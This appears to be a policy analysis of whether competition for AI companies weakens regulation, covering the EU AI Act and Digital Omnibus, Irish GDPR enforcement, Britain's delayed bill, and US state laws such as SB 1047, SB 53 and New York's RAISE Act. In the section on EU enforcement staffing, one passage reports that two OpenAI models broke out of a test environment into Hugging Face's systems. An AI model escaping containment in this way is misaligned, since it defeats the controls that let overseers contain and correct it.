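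South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the science ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to prepare. The Act lists strengthening "national competitiveness" among its purposes, but the grace period is a poor way to attract laboratories. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, so an American developer benefits from the grace period without moving to Korea. Complaints from companies already in Korea explain the grace period better, and any link to competition for investment is inferred.

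**India** has decided against a general AI law for now. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures, and state: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The guidelines present AI mainly as a means of domestic development. India's tax holiday shows that it wants foreign data centres, but there is no similar evidence that this aim shaped the guidelines. India also passed a strict rule in February 2026, requiring online platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. Fake videos harm Indian voters and celebrities, who can complain to their ministers.

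In December 2023, **Israel's** innovation and justice ministries published a policy that leaves AI to the regulators of each sector and advises against a broad AI law. Its stated aim is "responsible innovation", and it recommends staying in line with other countries' rules. Israeli companies make most of their sales abroad and must meet foreign market-access rules, so a very lax law at home would give them little advantage. Israel's support for its domestic industry is documented, but competition to attract foreign companies is at most an inference.

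Britain provides the strongest evidence that competition delayed an AI law, because ministers had announced one. In 2023 a Conservative government decided not to legislate, arguing that rigid requirements "could hold back AI innovation". Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Its ministers planned a short bill that would have required these companies to submit models for testing by the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested them only with the developers' consent.

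In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and because they were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the government postponed it again, saying it wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and it has since delayed the bill further. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the investor Matt Clifford, supports the Guardian's account. It called Britain's light approach "a source of strength relative to other more regulated jurisdictions" and advised ministers to preserve it, advice they accepted in January 2025.

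In Britain, the motive of attracting companies is documented, and the delayed bill gives some idea of what the government would have done otherwise. But it is unclear how much competition contributed to the delay. The change of US president made any law aimed at American companies a diplomatic risk, and the dispute over copyright had set musicians and publishers against the technology industry. Either might have stopped the bill even without competition for companies.

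### The case for light rules

Light rules can be good policy even if a government also hopes to attract companies with them. The best argument for them is that AI changes faster than statutes, whereas a government can rewrite guidance in weeks. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and organised it around particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators then had to add separate duties for general-purpose models partway through negotiations.

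Existing law also covers more than it may seem to. Using an artificial voice to commit fraud over the telephone is already a crime, and a medical regulator can refuse a diagnostic tool that doesn't work. Sector regulators know their own fields, and a general AI law might duplicate their work. This argument is strong for harm to customers and patients but much weaker for frontier development, because hardly any older law requires a laboratory to tell anyone what an unreleased model can do.

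Supervised testing is supposed to give governments the knowledge they lack. In October 2025 Britain proposed an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could try out products under temporarily relaxed rules while officials watched. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined frontier models before release, and its staff have expertise that many governments with stricter laws cannot match. But developers can stop cooperating, and those in a hurry or with something to hide are the most likely to do so. The postponed bill would have removed that choice.

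### Whether governments short of cash offer rules instead

Argentina's Súper RIGI consists mostly of tax cuts and financial guarantees, and it does not change AI law. The government's promise not to regulate AI appears to fit the prediction that governments short of cash will offer weaker rules, but it may simply reflect Milei's dislike of regulation.

Older investment contracts offer better evidence. A 2008 study for the World Bank's investment arm and the UN's special representative on business and human rights examined nearly 90 contracts and model contracts between governments and investors. Clauses that shielded investors from new environmental and social laws were common outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and rare inside it. Poorer governments were apparently more willing to exempt investors from future rules. But they also had weaker courts and less stable politics,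 and investors may have asked for more protection because of those risks rather than because the governments lacked money.

Among governments that want AI companies, there is little sign that those with less money for subsidies regulate more lightly. Japan promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, in public support for chips and AI by 2030 and still chose a law without fines. Saudi Arabia has one of the world's largest state investment funds and proposes to let foreign law apply in its territory. Britain is richer than Argentina, yet it postponed its AI bill. Kenya and Nigeria, which have far less to spend on subsidies, have drafted binding laws.

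The prediction that governments, rich or poor, are lenient about frontier development but not about harm to their own voters fits the evidence somewhat better. India's labelling rule is consistent with it, as is the Argentine senators' interest in substations. South Korea fits less well because its law places duties on developers of the largest models, although the fines are trivial. A simple alternative explanation is that voters notice fake videos and power cuts but have never seen an accident with a frontier model.

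## Delay and uneven enforcement in the European Union

The European Union has done almost the opposite of what that prediction implies. In July 2026 it postponed its rules on AI for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, where a bad system harms European voters. Six days later, its powers over frontier model developers took effect on schedule. Nearly all of those developers are American, so the EU had few jobs to protect among them. Many of the companies that got more time because of the delay are European manufacturers, banks and software firms.

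EU institutions publish their proposals, and national governments' position papers tend to leak, so it is easier than in most places to compare what the EU first planned with what it enacted.

### The dispute over foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for general-purpose models, then often called foundation models, to the draft AI Act. By the autumn Spain, which chaired the negotiations among national governments, was working on a tiered version with stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November Germany, France and Italy reversed their position and rejected this version, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought could endanger the whole Act.

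In a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany called for the Act to regulate applications of AI and not the underlying technology. Developers of foundation models would have had to provide a "model card" describing what the model could do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. Otherwise they would have followed codes of conduct, an arrangement the governments called "mandatory self-regulation". Penalties could have been introduced only after an observation period, repeated breaches that the developer failed to correct, and an impact assessment.

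France, Germany and Italy said they wanted to help "European players" emerge in "the global race of AI". Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said the EU had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

Two start-ups had lobbied for much the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between the German developer Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications and not models. Mistral, founded in April 2023, had 22 employees. It had help from Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O had called for more regulation, even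 if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States.

The table compares the three governments' demands with the law that followed.

| | What the governments wanted | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | A model card and a code of conduct | Binding duties on documentation, copyright and disclosure of training data |
| The most capable models | No separate tier | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity, normally above 10^25 training operations |
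| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments lost on every point in the table, but the companies they were defending were content. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive said it was fine. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that most of the duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, disappeared in the final negotiations. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) says that the three governments' pressure produced exceptions for open-source models, and concludes that they acted essentially to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

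National governments weakened the AI Act for the sake of AI companies, though by less than they tried to. The episode looks more like fear of falling behind a foreign rival than like governments bidding for companies that can move. The start-ups usually argued that the Act would kill a "sovereign" European industry, and moving abroad would not have freed them from it, because it applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based.

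Even that does not explain why the governments opposed tiers. A higher tier would have put the heaviest duties on OpenAI and spared small European developers, so a government that cared only about Mistral should have welcomed it. Perhaps the governments expected their own companies to reach the threshold soon. Critics suspected another reason. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, said many people involved noticed that Microsoft and Google lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case for them. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024. The timing suggests that the companies coordinated, but does not prove it.

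### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act. The European Commission published the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the national governments failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the first of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

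| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under machinery law, which the Commission must bring into line by August 2028 |
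| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Supervised general-purpose models | Also has sole charge of most systems that developers build on their own models, and of AI in very large online platforms |
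| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay gives some systems a lasting exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Most software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but companies will have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

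The Omnibus also made smaller concessions. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also extended simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

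The powers that took effect on schedule are substantial. The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose the fines in the Act (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

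### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

In the regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities, and argued that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, the company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

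This account fits the timetable well. Developers of general-purpose models had a code of practice, finished in July 2025, and their duties went ahead. The high-risk duties lacked standards and were delayed. The Commission had originally proposed that these duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the new 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the governments replaced this with fixed dates, which make it easier for companies to plan but give them the whole delay even if the standards arrive early.

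The EU softened the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. Late standards do not explain this change, because the duty needed no technical standard. Legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason. The change fits a wider campaign to make Europe more competitive, which draws heavily on a report that Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in September 2024.

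Draghi argued in his report that inconsistent and restrictive rules hold back innovative companies in Europe and push founders towards American investors. Of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Those moves predate the AI Act, so they are not evidence of its effects. A year after the report, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the wider Omnibus package as a response to the Draghi report, meant to cut administrative burdens by 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones by 2029.

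In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also publicly asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. The Commission immediately ruled out a pause, but four months later it proposed one for the high-risk duties only. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose country has a large machinery industry, lobbied for the machinery change.

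American companies had concentrated their lobbying on the code of practice for general-purpose models. In a report covered by Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused large technology companies, mostly American, of pressing the Commission to weaken the code.

US government pressure on the EU over its digital rules is well documented. In November 2025, nine months after Vice President Vance's Paris speech, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in those rules. This pressure may have encouraged the delay, since American companies also sell high-risk systems, but it does not explain why the EU postponed the rules on those systems rather than the duties on general-purpose models. A government trying to help American AI developers would have wanted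 the general-purpose duties postponed. The EU left those duties unchanged and gave the AI Office more power over the same developers' products.

The effects of late standards and concern for European industry are harder to separate, because the duties without standards were also the ones that fell most heavily on European companies. The staff-training duty is one case where the two explanations predict different results, and it suggests that the wish to cut burdens had some influence of its own. Late standards still probably account for most of the delay.

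Better evidence about the reasons for the delay may come later. If the standards are ready in 2027 and governments still ask for another postponement, the lack of standards was not the main obstacle. The Commission's internal drafts from July to November 2025 would show whether officials chose to postpone before or after they concluded that the standards would be late. Evidence of American pressure could come from records of the trade talks, or from a case that the AI Office dropped while tariffs were under negotiation.

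None of this looks much like an attempt to draw AI companies to Europe. A developer in California that sells a hiring tool in Germany gets the same extra time as one in Berlin, so neither gains by moving. The delay does help European employers and factories that use AI, because the Act also imposes duties on them. Governments may have wanted to keep those businesses, but businesses that use AI are a much larger group than the AI industry.

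Critics attacked the changes from both directions. Industry lobbyists also wanted the law to instruct regulators, including the AI Office, to enforce the Act in a spirit of innovation. Parliament had supported a version of this for national authorities, but the final law does not include one. Meanwhile, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's whole digital package, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That seems too strong for the AI part as enacted. Companies can judge that a system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register such systems, but legislators kept a shorter form of registration and also added the two bans. Even so, because of the delay, someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will have fewer protections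 than the original Act promised.

Other critics worry more about enforcement. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules in full. According to Uuk, they object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary.

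### Ireland and the one-stop-shop

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows that countries with a single set of rules can still compete over enforcement. Under its "one-stop-shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. If a user in Madrid complains about TikTok, for example, the Spanish regulator passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because TikTok's base is in Dublin. The Irish regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and cannot agree with Ireland, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

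The system spares a company from answering to 27 regulators. It also lets the company choose its lead regulator by deciding where to put its European headquarters. Ireland hosts Meta, Google, Apple and many others, and depends heavily on the corporate tax they pay, so it has a reason to regulate them leniently.

Disputes among regulators are unusually direct evidence because they show both what Ireland proposed and what the others would accept. In 2021 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but after the Board intervened, the fine was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland planned to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but did not plan to fine it. The Board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. Ireland's fines for that year totalled more than €1.5 billion, according to Global Relay's *Administrative fines by Irish DPC down more than 50% in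 2024*, so most of the total came from a fine that the Irish regulator had not wanted to impose.

The Irish regulator argued that stopping the data transfers would solve the problem and that adding a fine would be disproportionate. Concern for local jobs may have made Ireland too lenient, but the other regulators may have been too severe because a large fine on Meta puts no Spanish or Austrian jobs at risk.

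More recent figures also support the regulator's case. It imposed €652 million in fines in 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2024*, and in April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for transferring users' data to China. Fines across Europe totalled about €1.2 billion in 2025, according to a law firm's survey reported in Irish Legal News' *Ireland at centre of GDPR enforcement in Europe*, so the TikTok fine alone made up more than two-fifths of the total. The regulator has also opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI (Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*).

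Large fines against a few companies reveal little about how the regulator handles ordinary complaints. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* reports that the regulator received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025, concluded 208 and rejected or dismissed 34. The regulator also reported 163 amicable resolutions, 41 per cent more than in 2024. Such a resolution may satisfy the person who complained without establishing whether the company broke the law.

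Workload is the main rival explanation for Ireland's record. A country of about five million people supervises companies with hundreds of millions of European users, and would probably be slow even if it had no interest in keeping those companies. Its regulator had 295 staff by the end of 2025 (Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*). But a shortage of staff does not explain why the regulator proposed small fines in cases it had already investigated.

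Hosting a company does not always make a regulator timid. Luxembourg, where Amazon has its European headquarters, fined the company €746 million in 2021.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act avoids the one-stop-shop for general-purpose models by giving the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on their developers, which it does through the AI Office. A developer that moves its European base from Dublin to Paris therefore keeps the same supervisor. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to more products. ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises the ChatGPT system as well as the models. But if a Munich company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, national authorities supervise the tool.

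For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company obstructs an inspection, national police can help, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

Central enforcement by the Commission removes member states' temptation to attract AI companies by enforcing the rules less strictly, but the Commission has conflicting interests too. It negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's AI industry, and its AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement. Central enforcement also means that a foreign government seeking leniency now needs to persuade only one institution.

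The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

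National authorities still oversee most high-risk systems, including those of banks, police forces and product manufacturers. The Act gives no country a lead role over these systems. If Ireland ignored a dangerous hiring tool from a Dublin company, France could still act against it on the French market. A lenient home regulator is therefore less valuable to a company than it is under data protection law.

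Member states can compete in other ways, though. They set their own penalties for high-risk systems, and the Act caps fines but sets no minimum. The Omnibus also lets each state decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles before they go on sale, so a company with a self-driving car can look for the country with the easiest terms. But states must agree a test plan with the company, ensure a high level of protection and notify the Commission of their testing framework.

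Many states have been slow even to set up their authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be the contact point for supervising AI, according to Gao. Administrative slowness seems a more likely cause than a wish to please companies. Ten member states have also received formal warnings for failing to name an authority under the EU's Data Governance Act, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes, and hardly any company chooses a country because of that law.

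## Threats to leave, state AI laws and federal preemption in the United States

EU countries share one AI Act and compete mainly over how they apply it. The United States has no general federal AI law, so its states can compete over the rules themselves. If companies' threats to leave weaken oversight at all, they should be most likely to do so in the United States.

### The warnings about California's first bill

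In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The technology industry lobbied hard against it (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Two weeks later OpenAI (2024) repeated the warning in a letter to Wiener, copied to Governor Gavin Newsom, and added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state.

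OpenAI predicted that other people would leave, but did not write that it would leave itself. Such a prediction does not commit the company to anything, and nobody can later show that it was bluffing. Bloomberg reported at the time, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had paused talks about larger offices in San Francisco because of uncertainty over California's rules. That is closer to a threat to leave, though OpenAI could easily resume the talks.

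Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California is weaker than her warning that they might withhold their models from the state. A company that incorporated in Nevada but kept selling to Californians would still have had to obey the bill, as Wiener replied in an exchange covered in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Withholding models from California would have avoided the bill, but the company would have lost nearly 40 million potential users.

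California's legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August, after softening the text. The changes were apparently more a response to companies that negotiated over details than to threats to leave. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, a Board of Frontier Models replaced a planned enforcement agency called the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had asked for that agency's removal in July without threatening to leave. Most legislators seem to have discounted the warnings and voted as they had intended.

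### Why Newsom vetoed it

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it might curtail innovation. He rejected the view that California should leave the problem to the federal government.

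Newsom's main reason for the veto, that the bill focused too narrowly on big models, does not fit what he did a year later. He signed a law with the same threshold of computing power and an additional revenue test that puts most of its duties on very large companies, so his objection should have applied even more strongly to the second law.

There is some evidence that Governor Gavin Newsom worried about losing AI companies when he vetoed SB 1047. His veto message did not mention companies leaving, but he noted in it that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In May 2024 he had told an AI conference that the state could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much. But the companies that might have left were also lobbying him, and senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed the bill. He might have vetoed it because of that pressure even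 if he had been sure that no company would leave. Competition for companies probably influenced the veto, but nothing in the public record shows that it was decisive.

### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the new bill narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". The table compares California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it, with California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it.

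| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, in enough detail for an outsider to check | Must publish a framework and follow it |
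| Dangerous models | No release, and no use beyond training and testing, if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft or escape of a model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; theft only if it results in death or injury |
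| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train such models, and be able to cut them off | No duty |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None to oversee developers |

If a developer spent $500 million on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $150 million for a later one. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million.

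The ban on dangerous models was probably the largest loss. It applied to any use beyond training and evaluation, so it would have covered internal deployment, which is hard to regulate through market-access rules. For example, it would have barred a developer from letting an unreasonably dangerous model write code for its engineers. Under SB 53, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of that risk, but it can keep using the model.

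Some of SB 53's requirements were new, though. Developers must publish a report with every new frontier model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law in force in 2024 required almost nothing of the kind, so SB 53 clearly increased oversight.

Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked for consistent national rules and cited competition with China. Other companies put millions of dollars into a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Newsom signed it anyway, so heavy lobbying alone does not explain a veto. The bill's cost to the companies seems to have mattered.

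### Whether any developer left California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California. This is weak evidence against the idea that any state safety law drives developers out, because complying with SB 53 costs them little and moving would not have exempted them from it. It is little evidence of how they would have responded to SB 1047, which never took effect.

xAI has come closest to leaving California. SpaceX, Elon Musk's Texas-based rocket company, bought it in February 2026. But Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, and when he moved SpaceX out of California in 2024, he blamed a law about schools and gender identity.

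*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) counts 32 of the top 50 AI companies in the state, the same number as a year earlier, so the figure is probably old. The statement's other figures are more useful. In 2024 California had 15.7 per cent of American job advertisements in AI, compared with 8.8 per cent in Texas, and Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups. With that lead, California can lose a few companies without much damage, and it has less reason than most states to expect to lose them.

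A more serious threat concerned California's oversight of charities. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion to a more conventional business. OpenAI denied having any such plan. California's attorney general could intervene because OpenAI had begun as a charity with assets in the state. In October he let the conversion go ahead with conditions, and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay. Sam Altman said afterwards that he had told the attorney general OpenAI would not threaten to leave. It is unclear how much the possibility of a move affected the negotiations, but the attorney general's request for a promise to stay suggests he thought the company could leave.

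### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly proposed replacing its text with that of SB 53. The compromise she signed in December dropped the ban, limited the law to developers with revenue above $500 million, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

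The law Hochul signed is weaker than the bill legislators had passed, but in some ways stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees them. A governor who wanted to take laboratories from California would have signed a law weaker than California's, not a slightly stricter one.

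Hochul's explanation was that the law created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. This is closer to Magnuson's race to the middle, in which states copy rules that companies already know, than to a race to the bottom. California's SB 53 made it easier for New York to adopt a frontier AI law, but it also gave opponents of a stronger law a ready-made alternative. Whether Hochul would have signed the original bill without SB 53 cannot be known. She might well have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed the California bill it was modeled on.

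States can also coordinate instead of competing for AI companies. According to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois urged frontier developers in a joint letter to agree on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. The lawmakers were asking companies to slow down in all three states at once.

### Colorado repeals a law it never used

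Colorado backed down more completely. Its AI Act of May 2024 required developers, and organisations that used AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but wrote that he was concerned about its effect on an industry important to the state. He also did not want each state to have its own AI law, and he asked legislators to revise Colorado's before it took effect.

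In August 2025, after technology companies and consumer groups failed to agree on who should be liable for discrimination, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, it repealed the act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

Colorado's replacement law is narrower but still has practical consequences for the systems it covers, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. That reading is generous, because people whom an AI system treats unfairly between February 2026 and January 2027 will have neither law to rely on.

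According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement was suspended in October because xAI had sued over the old law in April. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise does not bind him. The Chamber wanted twelve months to comply after the final rules, an estimate of their cost, and closer alignment with federal law and other states' laws. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules.

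Polis's statement is good evidence that concern for local industry affected the law, but weaker evidence of competition with other states, because a governor can worry about burdens on companies that cannot leave. A company also could not have avoided the law just by moving its office to Utah. Palantir, a data-analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026 but gave no reason in its announcement.

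By then, Colorado was also under pressure from a lawsuit challenging the Act and from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump singled it out. Most of the arguments over the final draft rules, at least in the Chamber's comments, were about cost and timing. Colorado businesses could have made those arguments even if the state had no other states to compete with.

### What Texas and Utah waive

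Texas presents itself as a friendlier home for technology companies. In December 2024 a Republican legislator there published a draft AI law similar to Colorado's, with duties for anyone who built or used high-risk systems. Business groups opposed it, and free-market think tanks warned that it would drive investment away. The version that passed in June 2025 mostly bans a few intentional abuses, such as designing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully.

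The Texas law also set up a sandbox, in which an approved company can test a product for up to 36 months without licences that state law would otherwise require. The state may not punish the company for breaking a rule that the scheme has waived, but officials cannot waive the law's own bans or any federal law. To apply, a company sends the state's information technology department a description of its product, an assessment of the benefits and risks, and a plan for dealing with any harm. Companies in the sandbox report every three months.

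Under a similar scheme, Utah has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Patients in Utah bear the risk of the software's mistakes, so state officials have good reason to watch the trial closely.

Neither scheme offers much to a frontier laboratory, and both are better suited to attracting product trials than headquarters. Texas has no rule on training or internal deployment to waive, and a company can use a waiver to test a product on Texans while staying in San Francisco.

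The change to the Texas bill fits the theory of competition better, because an earlier draft was stricter and opponents had warned about its effect on investment. But the redraft came in March 2025, two months after President Trump took office and revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety. Republican legislators had a partisan reason to drop a bill that resembled one from a Democratic state, and business groups had lobbied for the same result.

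In 2026, Axios reported that the White House had told Utah's Republican legislators it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill failed. The pressure came from the legislators' own party in Washington rather than from a company or a rival state.

### Three arguments for overriding state laws

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, usually make several arguments together, though each implies a different remedy. OpenAI's 2024 letter to Wiener contains all the arguments below.

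The patchwork argument is about complying with many laws at once. If New York requires a report within 72 hours and California requires a different one within 15 days, a developer needs two procedures. This problem doesn't depend on companies' ability to move or on competition with China, and a uniform law solves it however strict that law is. California's SB 53 reduces the problem by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports. New York also largely copied California's law, so frontier developers face less of a patchwork than one might expect from the number of state AI bills.

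The investment argument is that a strict state will lose companies to a lax one. That is an argument against a state acting alone, but not for leaving every state without rules. If the argument is correct, a federal minimum standard would help.

The argument that any rule slowing American developers helps China applies to federal laws as much as to state laws, so someone who believes it strongly will not be satisfied by a strict national standard.

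Asking whether someone would accept SB 1047 as a federal statute helps show which argument they rely on. Someone concerned only about the patchwork of state laws should say yes.

### From a ten-year ban to no preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal AI rules to replace them, so it would have ended the patchwork of state laws by removing most of the oversight they provided.

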